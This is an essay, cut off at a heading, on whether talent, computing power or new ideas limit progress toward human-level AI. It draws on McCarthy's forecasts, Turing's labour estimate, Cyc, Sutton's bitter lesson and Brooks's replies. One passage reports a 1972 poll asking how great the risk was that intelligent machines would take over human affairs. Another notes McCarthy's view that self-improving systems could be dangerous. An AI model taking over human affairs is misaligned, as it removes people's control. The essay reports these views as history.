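# Is the research talent needed for human-level AI now available?

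## What would it mean for talent to be the limit on AI progress?

Human-level AI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Researchers have pursued it since the field took shape at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, and they still disagree about what stands in the way. Some think that a basic idea is missing and that only a few exceptional people could find it. Others think the work mostly needs many competent researchers, or that computing power, data and money matter more than people. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes John McCarthy, who named the field, asking in 1977 for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The field has since grown from a few hundred people to a very large profession, and AI systems now do part of the research.

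"Any intellectual task" is a demanding standard. In a later lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress had tempted people to redefine the goal by leaving to humans parts of the task that the program ought to do. A system that writes excellent code under a person's direction therefore falls short of the standard. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean much the same thing as human-level AI, sometimes with extra conditions such as a limit on cost.

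Talent is the limit on AI progress if more of it would speed progress most, while more of the other inputs would add little. A laboratory with a hundred biologists and one microscope, for example, would gain more from a second microscope than from another biologist. AI research has several inputs that could be the limit, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training the finished model, and data. Which one is the limit depends on how easily the others can substitute for it. Economists have only begun to measure this for AI, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two economic models of the same four companies.

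### Three views of what is missing

The breakthrough view is that human-level AI requires one or a few ideas that only exceptional people are likely to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a strong case that such an idea is missing. He argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, do not have it. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a rather small genome. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which he takes to be a single general learning algorithm running across some 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation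 that can do what it does, so there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody knows how to write down.

Byrnes thinks that if someone did find it, little work would remain. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and contrasts this with the millions in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*.

One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the idea already. Byrnes concedes that sudden, overdue breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which looks simple now but followed decades of confusion. This is a fair reply, but the argument from the brain supports only the half of the breakthrough view that says an idea is missing. It gives no reason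 to think that finding the idea takes a genius, and putting wheels on suitcases didn't take one.

On the workforce view, human-level AI depends on getting enough hours of competent research, which a large field can supply. Its model is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe it as the work of many engineers whose efforts average out to a smooth curve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that keeping to that curve took more and more researchers, because ideas become harder to find as a field matures. On the workforce view, this is why small fields stall and growing ones keep advancing. Scott Alexander argues similarly in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, the two effects roughly cancel, and major advances keep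 arriving at about the same intervals. One difficulty for this view is that researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this in its model of AI progress, where doubling the effort can yield less than double the progress.

The resources view is that human-level AI is limited mainly by computing power, data and money, and that enough talent is already available. An old version predicts that AI will arrive in the year computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if no new insight is needed, and that people making such predictions often don't show that this is so.

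A better version of the resources view accepts that progress needs new ideas but denies that they are scarce. Alexander argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue in the past, after older methods stopped turning extra computing power into better results. If LLMs stall, he expects the leading companies to try the proposals they already have until one works. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model consistent with this view, in which the pace of progress depends on the computing power given to research and the capability of current AI models, but not on the number of human researchers. The model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the pace of progress. Because these are assumptions, the model illustrates the resources view but is not evidence for it.

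### Discovery and engineering

Much of this disagreement is about whether human-level AI is an engineering problem, where people know the principles and have to apply them, or a discovery problem, where they still have to find the principles.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina (2019) argued that general AI had neither known principles nor an agreed test of success. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was mostly engineering. Martin and Halina point out that it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics when it began in 1942. The remaining problems were hard but specific: separating one isotope of uranium from another, making enough plutonium, and getting the plutonium to detonate. After the first test explosion, everyone involved knew they had succeeded.

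Someone who holds the resources view could answer that AI now has something close to a principle. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more computing power in training, and a company can follow them without any theory of intelligence. Byrnes disputes that they lead all the way to human level. This disagreement matters a good deal for the value of extra staff, because more people and money shorten work on an engineering problem fairly predictably, while on a discovery problem they allow more attempts.

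### What counts as talent, and as available

People use "talent" to mean several things, including raw ability and trained skill, and a shortage of each calls for a different remedy. Raw ability is what a person could do with the right training, and AI companies can look for it but cannot create it. Trained skill includes mathematics, programming and experience running large experiments, which universities and employers can teach in a few years.

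Research taste is harder to define precisely. It is skill at choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and at interpreting the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separate it from implementation (writing code, debugging and running experiments) and measure part of it. They gave human experts a research problem and had them design experiments. The same AI coding agent carried out every participant's experiments, so the experts' coding skill could not affect the results. By the paper's definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the experimental taste.

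This definition makes taste a partial substitute for computing power. A team with poor judgement will waste computing power and may conclude that it needs more, when better researchers would have helped as much. However, the test doesn't measure how well researchers choose problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem in advance. On the breakthrough view, that choice may matter most.

Finally, able people have to be working on the right problem. The Manhattan Project was unusual in this respect too, because many of the physicists who had created the new physics fled Central Europe in the 1930s, and the war then allowed the United States to put almost everyone with the relevant talents to work on a single goal. Martin and Halina note that AI researchers work mainly for companies pursuing their own products and profits. Alexander expects the leading companies not to risk money on new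 paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, very few of the world's many brilliant AI researchers could be working on the right one.

"Available" also has two possible meanings. The weaker claim is that people now alive could build human-level AI, given enough time. The stronger claim is that more or better people would not make the work go much faster. A town with one good builder can eventually get a hundred houses built, which satisfies the weaker claim, but a second builder would speed up the work. The resources view requires the stronger claim. Someone who holds the workforce view can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one for as long as the field is too small. A pessimist about breakthroughs might doubt even the weaker claim, which nobody can settle until somebody succeeds. The stronger claim is easier to investigate because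 it implies that adding good researchers today should make little difference.

### Why it matters for forecasting

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions that AI will come from "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from predictions that it needs new insight. People are reasonably good at forecasting grind. Even video games, which involve plenty of creative work, tend to come out not absurdly far from their announced dates. Insight is harder to forecast. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even though they know what the conjecture is. The insight that AI is supposed to lack should be even harder to predict, because nobody can state what it is.

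Under the breakthrough view, the date is close to unpredictable. Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait. This is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old when he wrote, so he puts the median wait for an equally large advance at nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. The same rule implies a 25% chance that the wait is longer than 27 years. That leaves only a 50% chance that the wait is between 3 and 27 years, and a range that wide is little help in planning. Alexander argues, however, that anyone who thinks a new paradigm is necessary should still take seriously the chance that it comes soon.

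The date of human-level AI depends on the growth of the field under the workforce view and on the growth of computing power under the resources view. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, shows how much this choice can matter. He treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials and estimates the chance of success by the end of 2036, where success means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. When he counts each calendar year as a trial, he starts with a 1 in 300 chance for 1956 and lowers it slightly after each failure, to 1 in 301, then 1 in 302. By 2021 the chance is about 1 in 365 per year, which adds up to roughly 4% over the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

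Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in its summary of the method that a trial can also be a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson's central estimate is 8% when he counts researcher-years and 15% when he counts computing power. Both quantities were growing fast, so the coming years held many more trials than if each year counted as one. The figure for computing power also reflects a later assumed start for serious attempts. The estimates are now old, but the highest is almost four times the lowest even though they all rest on the same record of failure.

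### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one idea is missing and each researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it in any given year. If *N* researchers search independently, the average wait is 100,000/*N* years. That is about 333 years with 300 researchers and about one year with 100,000.

The idea is equally hard to find in both fields. A researcher with a forty-year career has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding it, which broadly fits the breakthrough view. But how soon someone is likely to find it depends on the size of the field, as the workforce view holds, so the two views can both be partly right. A larger field also makes the date easier to predict. With 300 researchers, there is a one in ten chance that someone finds the idea within 35 years and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 767. With 100,000 researchers, the corresponding figures are about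 five and a half weeks and 2.3 years.

The example assumes that researchers make independent attempts, but real researchers read the same papers and follow the same trends. If 100,000 people pursue only 10,000 distinct approaches, the wait is ten years.

It also assumes that everyone is equally able, and this is where the two views differ. Suppose only one researcher in 1,000 could find the idea, and each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it in a given year. A field of 300 probably contains no such researcher. A field of 100,000 contains about a hundred, and the average wait is again around a year. But growth shortens the wait this much only if newcomers are as likely to be exceptional as the people who were there at the start. If the most gifted were drawn to AI early, when it was small and strange, few of the many researchers who joined later could find the idea, and the wait hardly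 fell.

A third assumption is that one idea is enough. If the field needs five, one after another, 100,000 researchers take about five years and 300 take more than 1,600. Progress is also steadier when it depends on a long series of discoveries instead of one, because lucky and unlucky searches partly cancel out, so overall it would look much like the result of routine work.

The example generously assumes that testing an idea requires no resources. If there are only enough machines for 1,000 of the 100,000 researchers to test an idea each year, the average wait goes back up to a century. Adding machines, but not researchers, would then shorten the wait.

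## Why did early AI researchers think a stroke of genius was needed?

In the 1950s, the founders of AI described machine intelligence as something a modest number of able people could produce by working at it. By 1972, John McCarthy thought it might need another Newton or Einstein, because nobody could say what the remaining problems were, and without knowing that, nobody could plan the work or estimate how many people it would take. He never settled on one version of this view, and not everyone shared it. Douglas Lenat, a younger researcher, for example, spent almost forty years working on the assumption that patient labour would be enough.

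### Estimates from the 1950s

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a machine to do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that the machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits. Turing himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he concluded that about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away.

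The arithmetic works if sixty people each write 1,000 digits every day of the year, which comes to about 22 million digits a year, or 1.1 billion in fifty years. If they work 250 days a year, they reach 750 million, which is close enough for a guess of this kind. Either way, the total is 3,000 person-years.

Turing wanted a quicker method than this plan, so he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that programming it would be easy, and he assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Researchers would try one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another. This removes most of the labour but adds a search for the right starting design. Turing could estimate the labour, but he said only that he hoped the search would go faster than evolution.

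In 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a much smaller effort. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study AI at Dartmouth College for two months, or less than two person-years. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), they based the proposal on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

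The proposal said that a carefully selected group could, in one summer, make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. This was optimistic, though more modest than a promise to solve AI. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) says that the meeting produced few tangible results, although it was the first gathering of several people who went on to lead the field.

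The organisers conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of them. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* attributes this remark to McCarthy. He held this view for the rest of his life, though his estimate of how hard it would be to learn to write such programs changed a great deal.

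McCarthy became the founding director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1964. According to his *New York Times* obituary (Markoff, 2011), the laboratory aimed to build a working artificial intelligence within ten years.

### McCarthy's argument

Eight years later, McCarthy was much less confident. In April 1972 he wrote to Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible. But he thought some fundamental discoveries were still needed, and that most likely nobody had yet identified the fundamental problems. "A stroke of genius like that of Newton or Einstein may be required," he wrote. He thought success might take anywhere from five to five hundred years.

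By the end of the year he no longer qualified this with "may". He wrote, in notes meant to justify continued funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, that it was clear that "some major stroke of genius is required", and possibly more than one.

In these notes, McCarthy also described intelligence as made up of many "intellectual mechanisms", and he saw the main task of AI research as identifying, studying and programming them. Where a task needed only mechanisms that researchers already understood, machines did it much better than people. The known mechanisms were enough for tasks such as playing chess and proving theorems, but only up to a point. On this view, a program that does worse than a person probably lacks a mechanism, and nobody had a list of the mechanisms still to be found.

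McCarthy thought no definite forecast was possible without that list. A single stroke of genius might leave only a few years' work, or the field might need many discoveries, one after another. His range of five to five hundred years covered both cases.

McCarthy probably meant this range, even though anyone asking a sponsor for money has a motive not to promise results by a certain date. He had already given Michie the same range in a private letter.

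Like Byrnes's argument from the brain, McCarthy's mainly shows that ideas were missing. He offered little evidence that only a genius could find them, beyond the comparison with Newton and Einstein. One of his own puzzles helps to separate these two claims. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, used it to show why knowledge matters more than searching. There are too many possible arrangements for any person or program to try one by one, and on a larger board even many helpers would make no real difference. But each domino must cover one white square and one black square, and the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover them.

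The insight here achieves what no amount of routine work could, yet a bright teenager can have it. If the missing ideas of AI are like this one, the field needs people to look at the problem in the right way, which may not take an Einstein.

### Bad methods or too few people?

In his memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), McCarthy gave a different explanation for slow progress, one that had little to do with genius. He repeated that human-level AI is possible, but thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of success by a specific time. He guessed that the problem was about as hard as designing an artificial animal in DNA that would breed true and have properties chosen in advance.

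McCarthy thought only some goals in AI needed a stroke of genius. He believed that human-level vision was out of reach of any planned programme, but that vision good enough for industry, the armed forces or cars was probably within "development range". So he thought money and staff could deliver useful machines, but not human-level AI on a schedule.

McCarthy described progress in the theory of AI as disappointingly slow, though no worse than in genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA. He blamed mainly "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas", which had kept people who wanted to do theory from working on the right problems. He thought researchers were confusing two kinds of problem. The epistemological problem is how to represent the world so that the answer to a question follows from the facts in the representation. The heuristic problem is how to find that answer in a reasonable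 time. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move, so chess is difficult only in the heuristic sense. Nobody had comparable rules for everyday life. McCarthy wanted the field to concentrate on finding them, as he had proposed in 1959, 1963 and 1968, but he admitted that he had not persuaded many people.

If capable people are working on the wrong problems, they could make faster progress by switching to the right ones, without waiting for a genius like Newton. Research taste would then be the scarce resource, but people disagree about whose taste to trust. McCarthy thought the right problems were the ones he was working on. But he did not ask the funding agency to impose his opinion, and wrote that scientists should settle the matter among themselves in the usual way.

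McCarthy said much the same in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, his answer to the Lighthill report. The British government's main funder of university science had commissioned the report, a critical survey of AI, from James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics. McCarthy rejected most of the criticism and then asked whether the field had deserved it. He remarked briefly that any scientists would achieve more if they were smarter and worked harder, then listed faults that were mostly of method. People programmed a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Mathematicians preferred theories that they could already express mathematically, even when these had little to do with intelligence. Nobody had written a comprehensive review of the field, mostly, he thought, because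 the field was confused about what its main approaches and issues were.

In the review, McCarthy also predicted that master-level chess would probably have to wait until programmers could easily and flexibly give programs general patterns of pieces. He had bet £250 that by 1978 a chess program would do better than the "experienced amateur" level that Lighthill described, and he lost when the Scottish player David Levy beat that year's best program. But five years later a machine called Belle reached the rank of master in the United States without the advance McCarthy expected, largely by using special hardware to examine far more positions.

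This should lower our confidence in McCarthy's sense of which problems needed an insight. His answer was that computer chess had become a sport and taught people little about intelligence, as if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies. That may be a fair complaint about the science, but in making it he concedes that machines could reach that level of play without a better understanding of intelligence.

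### What other researchers expected

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence were asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence. They were also asked when to expect significant industrial benefits, when AI and brain research would begin to contribute to each other, whether success would enhance human culture or cause it to waste away, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Michie published the results, but it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. About half of those who answered the question about a takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

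The poll cannot show whether others agreed with McCarthy about genius, because Michie reports no question about talent, the number of researchers or the need for a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises the answers on timing as roughly evenly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Researchers who believed that everything depended on an unpredictable stroke of genius would be unlikely to answer 20 years, so many respondents were probably more hopeful, though this is inferred from the dates alone.

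Michie himself was closer to treating AI as engineering. He listed seven abilities that a minimal working model of intelligence should have, including forming an internal picture of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan fails, and using its past successes and failures to improve what it knows. He wrote that by 1973 each ability existed in at least one experimental system, and some systems had most of them. Induction, the ability to draw general rules from particular cases, was the least understood, and he considered it the most interesting. He thought complete models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off, but he left open how long it would take to raise them to near-human performance.

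Someone with a checklist like this can assign people to its items. McCarthy would object that the list is incomplete, and that nobody knows how much is missing. The two men could not settle their disagreement by looking at what programs could already do, because they agreed about that.

### One Einstein or a century of work

McCarthy's best-known remark about talent survives in several versions. In 1977, he asked for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. BBVA OpenMind dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. Markoff quotes it as "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project", with no date. Neither gives a source, so it is safest to treat their details as attributed to McCarthy. He may well have made the joke more than once and changed the numbers.

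The versions differ in detail, but all of them include a few exceptional scientists and a large project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, so even a tenth of it would be a huge undertaking. The longest version lists 8.7 great scientists rather than one. If the joke reflects McCarthy's real opinion, he held the breakthrough view about the first stage of the work and something like the workforce view about the second.

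McCarthy was more explicit in 1984, when the journalist George Johnson interviewed him for an account of that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson (1984) quotes him as saying that AI might be a problem that "will fall to brilliance so that all we lack is one Einstein". People often repeat this line without adding that McCarthy thought it more likely that the field was at the start of a long, slow progression. He called AI one of the difficult sciences, like genetics, and said that getting to the bottom of it could conceivably take just as long. Johnson counts roughly a century from Gregor Mendel's experiments on plants to the discovery of the double helix.

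Genetics offers a rather different model of progress from Einstein's work. Many people built it up over several generations, and no single idea made the rest easy. Mendel's work was a founding stroke of genius, but other scientists largely ignored his results for more than thirty years, so they were of little use to the field until researchers rediscovered them in 1900.

McCarthy also told Johnson that progress had been slower than he had hoped but perhaps not slower than he had expected, since he had never thought the problems were almost solved. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's original goal of finishing in ten years.

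By this time some of his colleagues had begun to complain that too few people were working on theory. Minsky reckoned that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work in AI, and in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another veteran of Dartmouth, made a similar complaint about general theory. The cause was the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected in interviews with human specialists. Companies were hiring the people who might otherwise have taught and done basic research. Roger Schank of Yale told the 1984 convention that doing science had become the least appealing job on the market, though he had founded an AI company himself and admitted that his position was a little schizophrenic.

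These complaints are closer to the workforce view than anything McCarthy wrote in the 1970s. But Minsky and Schank wanted more of the able people to work on the unsolved problems. They were not asking for a larger AI industry, which they already had.

### Cyc and the bet on labour

Expert systems had an obvious weakness. Mycin, a program for diagnosing infections, had rules connecting the site of an infection with the bacteria likely to cause it, but no model of the human body. None of these programs had common sense, the everyday knowledge that a glass will shatter if it falls or that things put in water get wet.

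Researchers disagreed about how much work it would take to supply this knowledge. According to Johnson, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading promoter of expert systems, suggested compiling millions of rules. McCarthy hoped for a system with perhaps no more than 100,000, from which a new kind of logic could derive everything else, much as the rules of grammar and spelling implicitly contain all of literature. The hard part of McCarthy's approach would be inventing the logic, rather than writing everything down as Feigenbaum suggested.

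Lenat became known at Stanford for the Automated Mathematician, a program that ran unattended for several nights and rediscovered concepts such as multiplication and prime numbers. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. His staff would type in facts and rules, in a formal language based on logic, until the program could learn the rest by reading and asking questions. This approach turned common sense into a problem of labor. An often-repeated estimate from 1986 was that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

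By the late 2010s the project had used well over 1,000 person-years, about a third of Turing's total and at least three times what the estimate allowed. Cyc by then held around 25 million rules and assertions, about a hundred times the estimated number, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because many of the assertions are simple facts. Lenat's company sold Cyc for various commercial uses, but Cyc never became able to educate itself to anything like a human level, and the work was unfinished when Lenat died in 2023.

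Cyc is some of the best evidence for McCarthy's view. A lack of time or money could explain why most projects fall short, but Cyc received more labour than its founder had asked for. It does not refute the workforce view in general, because Lenat's team spent its thousand person-years on a single approach. Supporters of that view can say that a large field would have spread the same effort over many approaches and dropped this one sooner.

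### The 2000s

McCarthy's forecast hardly changed in three decades. In slides for a talk in March 2004, he again estimated that human-level AI was between 5 and 500 years away (McCarthy, 2004). He said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more Cyc axioms of the same kind, or bigger neural nets, which are programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and that his own would probably not be sufficient.

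By then McCarthy could at least name many of the problems. One was that common sense has no fixed boundary, so a programmer cannot list in advance everything that might be relevant. He illustrated this with the old question of how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a person might also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a line and measure the line, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the information. Another problem was how to reason with conclusions that new information can overturn. A program should assume that a bird can fly, but drop that assumption on learning that the bird is a penguin. Logicians, including McCarthy, had made progress on this since the 1970s, but he thought the existing methods were not enough.

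By 2004 McCarthy was also describing the person he hoped for in more ordinary terms, saying the work needed "someone young, smart, knowledgeable, and independent of the fashions in AI." Independence was the scarcest of these qualities, since McCarthy believed that hundreds of research groups were pursuing ideas limited by the same outdated philosophy. If he was right, those groups were making far fewer separate attempts at the problem than their number suggests.

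McCarthy's argument always had one large exception. In his letter to Michie, he mentioned that people might also reach human-level AI by building a system that improves itself in ways they don't understand. He thought this less likely to succeed than understanding intelligence first, and possibly dangerous, but in 1972 such efforts were too primitive to worry about. In 2004 he again allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone coming to understand intelligence. The stroke of genius he thought was needed was a discovery about how intelligence works. If a machine can learn what its designers don't know, they may not need that discovery, although they still have to find a good enough learning method. The 2004 slides also flatly dismissed bigger neural nets, and that claim has held up worse than anything else in them.

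Two years later, five attendees of the Dartmouth workshop met there again for its fiftieth anniversary. James Moor, the philosopher who organised the meeting, recorded their closing thoughts. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056. Minsky thought significant progress depended on a few bright researchers pursuing their own good ideas rather than simply continuing their advisers' work. He regretted that so many students were choosing business or law.

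Minsky seems to have assumed that such people existed and were doing something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was more pessimistic in his 2008 essay *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He described a lunch with the head of a corporate project whose declared aim was general AI. The man had good credentials, a budget and plenty of computing power, and he turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that people could start such a project without passing any test of ability. One anecdote is weak evidence about a whole field, but the essay also argues that the best person in the world may still not be good enough. The best physicist in ancient Greece might not have been able to imagine Newton. So we cannot learn whether any of today's researchers is good enough by comparing them with each other or with those of the past.

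Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel came closer than Michie's poll to asking researchers what limited progress. In *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), they reported the views of 21 people who had attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, although they disagreed strongly about when the main milestones would arrive and in what order. When asked about massive new funding, the respondents doubted that it would help much, especially if the money went to only a few approaches.

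The sample was tiny and included only people committed enough to human-level AI to attend a specialist conference when most of the field had other goals. Some of them may have worried that a large programme would support their rivals. Still, these researchers had good reason to want more money, and they doubted that a lack of it was the main obstacle. It makes sense that they disliked concentrating funding if AI still needed a discovery, because nobody knew which approach would lead to one.

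## What have leading researchers said since deep learning took over?

In 2012, eight years after McCarthy dismissed bigger neural nets, Geoffrey Hinton and his students used one to win ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, by 10.8 percentage points. Hinton had worked since the 1980s on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything* (2020), a lack of data and computing power had held the method back until then. In 2013, nearly every team in the contest used it.

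Leading researchers have since disagreed about what this success showed and what, if anything, is still missing. Richard Sutton concluded from the history of AI that computing power matters most. Hinton, John Carmack and Ilya Sutskever have all said that AI needs more new ideas. Sam Altman seems to agree, but thinks a great many people could find those ideas. Most of these people have a company or favourite method that benefits if others believe them, so their views call for some caution, though they may still be right.

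### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), who is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that make use of more computing power. He notes that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but a typical research project is too short for this to make much difference, so researchers behave as if they will always have the same machines. The obvious way to improve a program on a fixed machine is to give it human knowledge of the subject.

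Sutton thinks the same four steps then tend to follow. Researchers build their knowledge into the program. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. After a while progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way, because it makes the program too complicated to benefit from general methods. Finally, someone makes a breakthrough with the opposite approach, using far more computing power through search or learning.

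His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching very deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with learning by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on facts about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from examples did much better.

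If Sutton is right, hiring more talented people to do the wrong kind of work would not have helped. The chess and speech researchers were able people, and he calls their effort a colossal waste of time. But his argument is mainly about research taste. He wants researchers to look for general methods by which a program can discover things for itself, and inventing those methods still takes ideas. The history he describes supports the resources view only if good enough methods already exist or are easy to find, and he doesn't claim either.

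Sutton's career suggests that he doesn't believe AI only needs bigger computers. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* announced that he would work with Carmack at Keen Technologies, a small company that studies "the fundamental challenges of AGI". Someone who held that belief would have had little reason to join. Sutton also has an interest in the argument, since he spent his career on one of the general methods he recommends, learning from experience.

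### Did scaling do away with human ingenuity?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that large neural networks need as much human ingenuity as before, but in different places. The networks that had done so well at labelling images were convolutional neural networks, which people had designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would multiply the cost of training many times. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reports that the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson made the same objection to all of Sutton's examples. Sutton partly concedes the point by listing convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems keep.

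Brooks also thought that people put knowledge into the training data. One CNN for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour of a pixel depends on the lighting as well as the object, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of images. Better images and labels could fix the problem, but Brooks said this only moves the intellectual work to the people who prepare the data. He called it "sleight of hand" to present the result as AI succeeding without human help.

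Some of the best evidence for Sutton's side came the next year with OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that learned from internet text and was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Gwern, an independent writer with no AI company to promote, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, were surprised that the benefits of size did not diminish as expected. GPT-3 also weakened Brooks's point about data, because nobody had to label the text. Sutskever later said that developers of such models did not even have to decide which data to use, since they needed all of it.

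The work of preparing data has recently come back, because companies now follow this first stage of training with reinforcement learning, and people have to decide what the model should practise. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview published by Patel, Sutskever says he has heard that every company has teams producing new practice environments and adding them to the mix. Brooks had predicted something very similar. It is also a good example of the workforce view, since many people each make a small addition and nobody has to be a genius.

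Even building larger networks took skilled work. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* describes how Google researchers wrote DistBelief, software that spreads the training of one network across many computers. They used it to train a network about a hundred times larger than previous ones. A company can't get this result just by buying hardware, but it probably needs good systems engineers more than it needs a scientist of Einstein's caliber.

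A good argument for Sutton comes from Erik Larson, an AI critic who thinks the field has given up on understanding intelligence. In *5 More Mistakes About AI*, Larson complains that neural networks, unlike some rival methods, come with no mathematical guarantee of finding the best solution. Training improves a network in small steps, and it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. But Larson admits that a sufficiently large network has many acceptable solutions, and that training reliably finds one of them. So a problem that seemed to call for a new theory became much less important as networks grew.

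Brooks's warnings about cost have proved partly right. He noted that some computer architects thought the time needed to double the computation on a chip was going from one year to twenty, which would undermine Sutton's first premise. But companies kept adding computing power, partly by spending more, and in 2025 Sutskever called it "very big". Brooks was right that the cost would exclude universities. Larson writes that training the best models now takes so much money and equipment that very few organisations can do it.

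Brooks had a practical reason to care about this, since he builds robots and a small robot cannot carry a computer that uses thousands of watts. He was much more pessimistic than most of his colleagues. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that he expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, with humanlike intelligence perhaps arriving by 2200. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected humanlike intelligence by 2029. AI systems have gone far beyond what Brooks expected in language and programming, but the same can't be said of moving around a cluttered room as a mouse does.

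### Hinton and LeCun on what deep learning lacks

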